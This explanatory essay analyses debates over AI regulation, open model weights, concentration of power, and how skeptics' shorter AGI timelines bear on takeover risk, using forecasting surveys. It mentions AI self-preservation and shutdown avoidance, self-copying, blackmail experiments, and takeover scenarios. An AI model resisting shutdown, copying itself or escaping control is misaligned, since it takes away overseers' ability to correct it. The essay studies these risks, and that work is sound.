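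Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered only the largest models, which protected small firms, but he objected partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53 after seeing what the new reasoning models could do. He still worried about rules that concentrated power, so concern about capture does not rule out supporting a particular law.

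The government intervened most forcefully in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had released days before. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

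Dozens of security experts objected to the withdrawal. They wrote in a letter that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do the same things as Fable, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing "defensive security research," according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

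If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, it failed badly. Fear of extinction probably did not motivate the controls either, since Trump said in September that he had no such concerns and was worried about losing to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). But the episode supports the broader fear that a few people could decide who gets to use AI. A small company with one product might not have survived a ban that Anthropic got through in 19 days.

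Companies can restrict access without government help. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, the system switched to a weaker model and notified the user. If a request looked like distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the system switched without telling anyone. Researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source AI, and the company apologized and changed the safeguard, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

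The dispute that began in July 2026 comes closest to what LeCun and Ng described in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) puts the two companies on one side and researchers, startups and advocates of open models on the other. It notes that companies with closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI told Axios that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access."

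Yet opponents of regulation sometimes see a threat to open source where there may be none. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that people attacked a bill on catastrophic risks for "killing open source" even when told that in practice it imposed expensive requirements on closed models and no restrictions on open ones. He admitted that he hadn't yet read the bill.

### The critics' own interests

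Both sides lobbied for rules that suited them (The Star, *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, 2023). LeCun made his charge while working for Meta, the best-known Western company publishing large open models. That July, Meta (2023) had collected endorsements of its approach from executives and officials in many countries. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want to make its models a standard that other companies built on, as Google had done with Android, and then sell services around them.

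Ng signed the Mozilla statement as head of AI Fund, which builds and invests in startups. Three people from Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, also signed it, as did an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier signed it too, though they had no comparable stake. According to an account in Techdirt, executives whose companies made open models, or sold hardware to businesses that used them, privately prepared a case in 2026 that such models were good for the world.

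LeCun's later record suggests that he meant what he said. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* notes that Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model, in 2026. LeCun had left Meta by then, and he kept campaigning for open models. Through AMI Labs, though, he still has a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules on AI research.

### Does open release do more good than harm?

In a speech at the United Nations in 2026, LeCun argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that if a handful of companies own those assistants, the companies' biases will affect politics, language and culture everywhere. He wants a wide variety of assistants for the same reason people want a varied press, but most countries can't afford to build their own from scratch.

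LeCun's solution is Project Tapestry, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) describes alongside a transcript of the speech. Each partner trains a shared model on its own data and computers. The partners exchange only the model's numerical settings, so no country has to hand over its archives, and anyone can adapt the finished model. The project relies on the same pooling of knowledge that alarmed Hinton, but LeCun sees it as a way for small countries to catch up with large companies.

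Amodei objects, in Axios's summary, that a company that releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. In the attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and four break-ins succeeded before the company disrupted the campaign, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Keeping the model closed did not prevent the attack, but it allowed Anthropic to notice and intervene, which nobody could have done if the hackers had been running an open model on their own machines.

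LeCun thinks people greatly overstate such dangers. He compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century and called it "medieval obscurantism." The comparison fits chatbots that explain things more closely than it fits agents that act. Someone who reads a book on lockpicking still has to learn to pick locks, but an AI agent can carry out a break-in for someone who never learned how. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models, with their safeguards switched off, could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

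Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, as the security experts who protested in June argued. Their argument supports wide access, but not necessarily open weights, because a company can also give defenders access to a closed model. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, which it first offered only to vetted members of a program called Project Glasswing. This approach gives defenders a head start, but it also lets one company decide who qualifies as a defender.

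Keeping model weights secret may only delay misuse. Kelly estimated in The Technium in October 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI capability halves every six or seven months. If that continues, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost between about $60 million and $90 million to train in two years, and between $1,000 and $7,000 in ten. Anyone could then build a hacking system as good as today's best, even if companies had kept their weights secret. A few years' delay would still be valuable if people used it to fix the software that such a system would attack.

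Kelly takes the falling cost as a sign that AI will become less centralized. In The Technium's *Public Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2025, he was more worried. He thought that AI naturally tends towards a near monopoly, because the more people use a system, the more it can learn, and the better it gets, the more people use it. He proposed a public AI that nobody owned, run like the internet. (Since LLMs don't learn on the job, this loop is slower than he implied, though companies can train new models on old conversations.)

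His two predictions are compatible if old models become cheap while the best ones remain in a few hands. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) predicts that AI will keep moving into larger data centers, unlike computers, which shrank after the 1960s. A ten-year-old model on someone's phone would be fine for writing letters, but it would be little help against a company or government using a new one, because in a conflict the quality of each side's system matters relative to the other's.

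The case for openness is therefore strongest when a model can't do much damage and competition keeps prices and power in check. It is weaker for a model that can carry out a whole attack, because a mistaken release can't be undone. A sensible rule would base limits on release on tests of what a model can do. But someone has to run the tests and set the limits, and LeCun's warning about who influences such decisions applies here too.

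### Why these dangers don't replace takeover

The dangers of misuse and monopoly do not make a takeover less likely. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that many people find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape control, and mistakenly conclude that there is no risk of extinction. He sees the basic danger as the power that such AI would give to whoever uses it, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create.

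Bengio's formula for the chance of catastrophe illustrates the mistake. With the invented values used earlier, including 20% for deliberate misuse (*b*) and 30% for accidental misalignment (*c*), it gave 4.4%. A skeptic who thinks accidental misalignment is impossible can set *c* to zero, which lowers the result to 2%. But if he also thinks misuse is the real danger and raises *b* to 50%, the result is 5%, higher than the original 4.4%.

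The dangers can also make one another worse. If one company's AI runs in most offices, banks and armies, any hidden flaw in it affects all of them. If anyone can download a powerful model, nobody can recall it after discovering a flaw. People who misuse AI may remove its safeguards and tell it to copy itself or avoid being shut down, which would complete part of step 4 for the system.

LeCun could still put the more likely danger first, and some measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, would help with several dangers. But his fear of monopoly assumes that the companies can control what they build. If they can't, whatever power they have gathered could pass to their AI systems.

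## Whether timeline views and risk views can be separated

Chollet and LeCun brought their dates forward and left their views on takeover where they were. A single multiplication shows when that is reasonable. The chance that people build human-level AI by a certain date and that it then takes over is

P(people build it by that date) × P(takeover, if they do)

The second factor is the conditional risk. Suppose a skeptic raises his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 10% to 60%. If he puts the conditional risk at 0.1%, the product rises from 0.01% to 0.06%. If he puts it at 10%, the product rises from 1% to 6%. The product grows sixfold in both cases, but in the first it is still very small.

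Someone can consistently expect human-level AI much sooner and still think an AI takeover is unlikely, as long as their reasons for thinking so would still apply if human-level AI arrived next year.

A skeptic who shortens his timeline but keeps his overall estimate of takeover risk at 0.01% has also lowered his estimate of the risk if AGI arrives. When his probability of AGI rises from 10% to 60%, that conditional risk falls from 0.1% to about 0.017%, a sixth of what it was. He may have made this change without noticing and without any new reason to trust AI.

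Published figures are too vague to show whether LeCun shortened his AGI timeline without changing his view of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists his estimate of catastrophe as under 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put it under 1%. The second upper limit is a hundred times the first, and neither estimate covers a stated period.

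### Twenty-two people who agreed that powerful AI was coming

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and most of the worried participants were safety researchers. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and questioned each other on video calls. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the worried participants spent a median of 31.

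Skeptics and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. Dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its estimate for powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the worried group. This is approximate, since it divides one median by another, but it indicates that the groups disagreed almost entirely about how likely a catastrophe would be if powerful AI arrived.

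The groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never." The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep requiring people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the worried group gave 4%. In the skeptics' view, machines could match human ability centuries before they had comparable power. A skeptic who expects human-level AI in 2030 can still make this argument, but has to defend the long delay.

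The groups also disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about the next century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a drop to very low well-being, whether caused by misuse or by AI acting on its own.

| When the first such disaster happens | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
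| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.) Much of the skeptics' lack of concern was therefore about this century. One of them, under the alias James, said that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If someone with that view came to expect the same developments sooner, they would also have to move some of the later risk into this century.

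The study is limited evidence about takeover. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is. The study's definition of catastrophe also excludes a takeover in which people survive in large numbers. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they now thought such a takeover was more likely and extinction less likely.

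### How an earlier date can raise the conditional risk

The conditional risk may depend on when human-level AI arrives, which complicates the multiplication. Suppose the risk is 12% if human-level AI arrives within ten years and 4% if it arrives later. Someone who is sure that it will arrive eventually, and who raises the chance of an early arrival from 10% to 60%, should raise their estimate of the total risk from 4.8% to 8.8%.

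The obvious reason for such a difference is that an earlier date leaves less time for safety research and for laws, and as Bengio points out, governments are slow. In the 2023 project, a participant under the alias Xander was asked what it would mean if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Xander started from a 35% risk and added ten percentage points "for shorter timelines."

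The worried group also put the risk at 9% if countries enforced a pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22% if they didn't. Six months of extra research can hardly explain the whole difference. Countries that managed to agree on a pause would probably handle other problems better too, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took clues like this into account.

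The best reply is that some years of preparation are more useful than others. Researchers in 2005 had plenty of time, but they had no language models to study. If human-level AI comes soon and from familiar methods, it will closely resemble today's systems, and people can learn something useful about it from experiments such as Anthropic's work on blackmail. LeCun can't give this reply, because he expects human-level AI to come from a different method. Rapid progress also gets people's attention. GPT-4 had just come out when the 2023 project began, yet six of the worried participants lowered their estimates over the following weeks and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because the public and governments had begun to respond.

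Nobody in the project found an easy way to weigh these effects against each other. The participants considered a scenario in which the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would probably require very powerful AI. Ten thought a catastrophe by 2100 would then be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that such fast growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

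An earlier date also removes a reason not to worry. Ng openly relied on AI being far off in his remark about overpopulation on Mars, but a distant date can also lower someone's estimate of the risk if human-level AI is built, even when they don't mention it. A person who expects human-level AI in fifty years can assume that somebody will have worked out how to control it by then, but a person who expects it in five needs some idea of who will do this and how.

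Shorter timelines don't weaken a skeptic's case if it never depended on AGI being far off. Kelly thought in 2017 that "smarter than humans" was a meaningless phrase, and that objection doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. One way to find out whether a skeptic relied on long timelines is to ask whether the prospect of human-level AI within ten years would have alarmed him in 2016. If so, he needs to explain why it doesn't now.

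The last reason is that a person who has been surprised by AI's abilities should trust his related forecasts less. Such surprises have been common:

- In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.
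- In 2025, a quarter of the experts in another survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems.

Very low risk estimates are especially sensitive to a loss of confidence in the theory behind them. Suppose a skeptic's theory implies a conditional risk of 0.1%, and he thinks the risk would be 10% if the theory were wrong. If he is 99% sure of the theory, his overall conditional risk is about 0.2%. If a few bad surprises reduce his confidence to 80%, his overall risk rises about tenfold, to 2.1%, even though the risk implied by the theory is still 0.1%.

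A skeptic can answer that predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting what it will do. Surprises should also make alarmed people less certain, which would lower very high risk estimates. It is also unclear whether alarmed people are better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although the experts had been far more worried about AI.

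The experts may have done better on AI alone. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page with a machine-written summary, says that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts had given them 24.6%. But this counts only the advances that happened, so someone who predicted every possible advance would have looked best. Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated companies' revenue.

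A surprise about AI progress weakens some forecasts more than others. Chollet misjudged how quickly companies could add test-time adaptation to language models. His claim that there will be no intelligence explosion is also about the speed of AI progress, so the mistake should make him less sure of it. The mistake has much less bearing on whether engineers can build a safe objective.

The skeptics in the 2023 project largely separated their views on timelines from their views on risk. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure, but said that such a success would leave their estimate of catastrophe at about 0.12%. Evidence of dangerous behavior would affect them more. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, their estimate would rise to 1%.

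### What each skeptic relies on

Most of the skeptics' reasons fall under five premises: human-level AI is far away (distance), language models don't lead to it (off-ramp), it won't improve itself explosively, engineers can build it to stay under control, and no machine will be superhuman in the way people fear.

| | Distance | Off-ramp | No explosion | Control by design | No superhuman minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
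| Chollet | formerly | yes | **main reason** | partly | in 2017 |
| LeCun | partly | yes | yes | **main reason** | no |
| Kelly | partly | no | yes | formerly | **main reason** |
| Agüera y Arcas | for superintelligence | no | partly | no | no |
| Cowen | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Does a shorter timeline weaken it? | yes | depends on why the date moved | somewhat | somewhat | hardly |

The last two men's main reasons don't fit any column. Agüera y Arcas stresses that AI depends on people for power and chips, while Cowen stresses that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do. Neither reason involves a date, although Agüera y Arcas's would weaken if robots improved quickly.

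A shorter timeline can weaken the premise that language models are an off-ramp from the path to AGI, depending on what shortened it. Chollet moved his date after o3, which OpenAI built on a language model, so the evidence that shortened his timeline also made language models look more relevant to AGI. If LeCun moved his date because of progress with world models, the change would not weaken his version of the premise.

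The date of human-level AI doesn't determine what happens afterwards, so Chollet can expect it in 2030 and still reject an intelligence explosion, though his misjudgment of the speed of progress is a reason for less confidence. A shorter timeline weakens LeCun's argument that AI can be made controllable by design, because he plans to develop that control in stages and would have less time for each.

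Some of the premises also conflict. Kelly wrote that "we have time" to prepare, but if the kind of mind in question can't exist, no preparation is needed. LeCun promises safe design, but if Cowen is right that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, nobody can foresee that its guardrails will work. Chollet's claim that language models are an off-ramp from the path to AGI contradicts Agüera y Arcas's claim that they are already AGI, unless the two define AGI differently. If the five skeptics' reasons contradict each other, their agreement is weaker support for their conclusion than it seems.

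A less visible problem is that some premises stand or fall together. Suppose each of the last three in the table has an 80% chance of being true, and any one of them would be enough to prevent a takeover. If they are independent, the chance that all three are false is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But LeCun's method of control requires gradual progress, so if an intelligence explosion happens, his safeguards probably fail too. At the extreme, if those two premises always fail together, they count as one, and the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. To get the risk down to 0.1%, someone would need to be 90% sure of each of three independent premises, or about 97% sure of each of two, but the evidence doesn't justify 97% confidence in any of the three.

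### What surveys of researchers show

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 replies, that date moved up to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in 2022, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and 5% again in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 figure, along with a mean of 16.2%, for the 1,321 people who answered a comparable question.

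Because the 2023 question had no deadline, a shorter timeline should leave researchers' answers unchanged if they think the conditional risk doesn't depend on the date. The median did stay at 5%. But the two surveys had different respondents, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so many researchers could have become somewhat more worried without changing the median.

The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-odds date was 2116 rather than 2047. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, more than five times as much as it moved in the year ChatGPT came out.

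Many researchers think AI will probably turn out well but still see some risk of an extremely bad outcome. In a 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, about a third of everyone surveyed, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

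Medians can't show whether the people who expect AI soonest also fear it most. Severin Field comes closer to showing this, because he asked the same people about several of the skeptics' premises. He emailed 1,090 AI experts and received 111 replies. He defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
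| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too distant to worry about and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible if these respondents had nearer catastrophes in mind, such as a terrorist using AI. Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to call AGI too distant, and more likely to think that existing methods could produce it. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship program.

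In Field's survey, the most strongly correlated opinions concerned control. People who thought of AI as a tool also tended to think that someone could switch it off and that the risks were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. But Field asked when people should build AGI rather than when they would, so his results can't show whether expecting AGI soon makes experts more afraid.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The skeptics in the 2023 project are stronger evidence against his suggestion. After a median of 80 hours, they could summarize the other side's arguments well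 and still put the risk at 0.12%.

The most recent figures on AGI dates and attitudes toward AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted that April and May. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good.

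| Group | Eight-hour tasks by | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| General public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The groups that expected faster progress were also more hopeful, whereas Hinton and Bengio grew more worried as their timelines shortened. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, such as how much their members know about AI or how secure their jobs are. Someone can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still put the chance of takeover at 5%, as many of the optimists in the 2023 survey evidently did.
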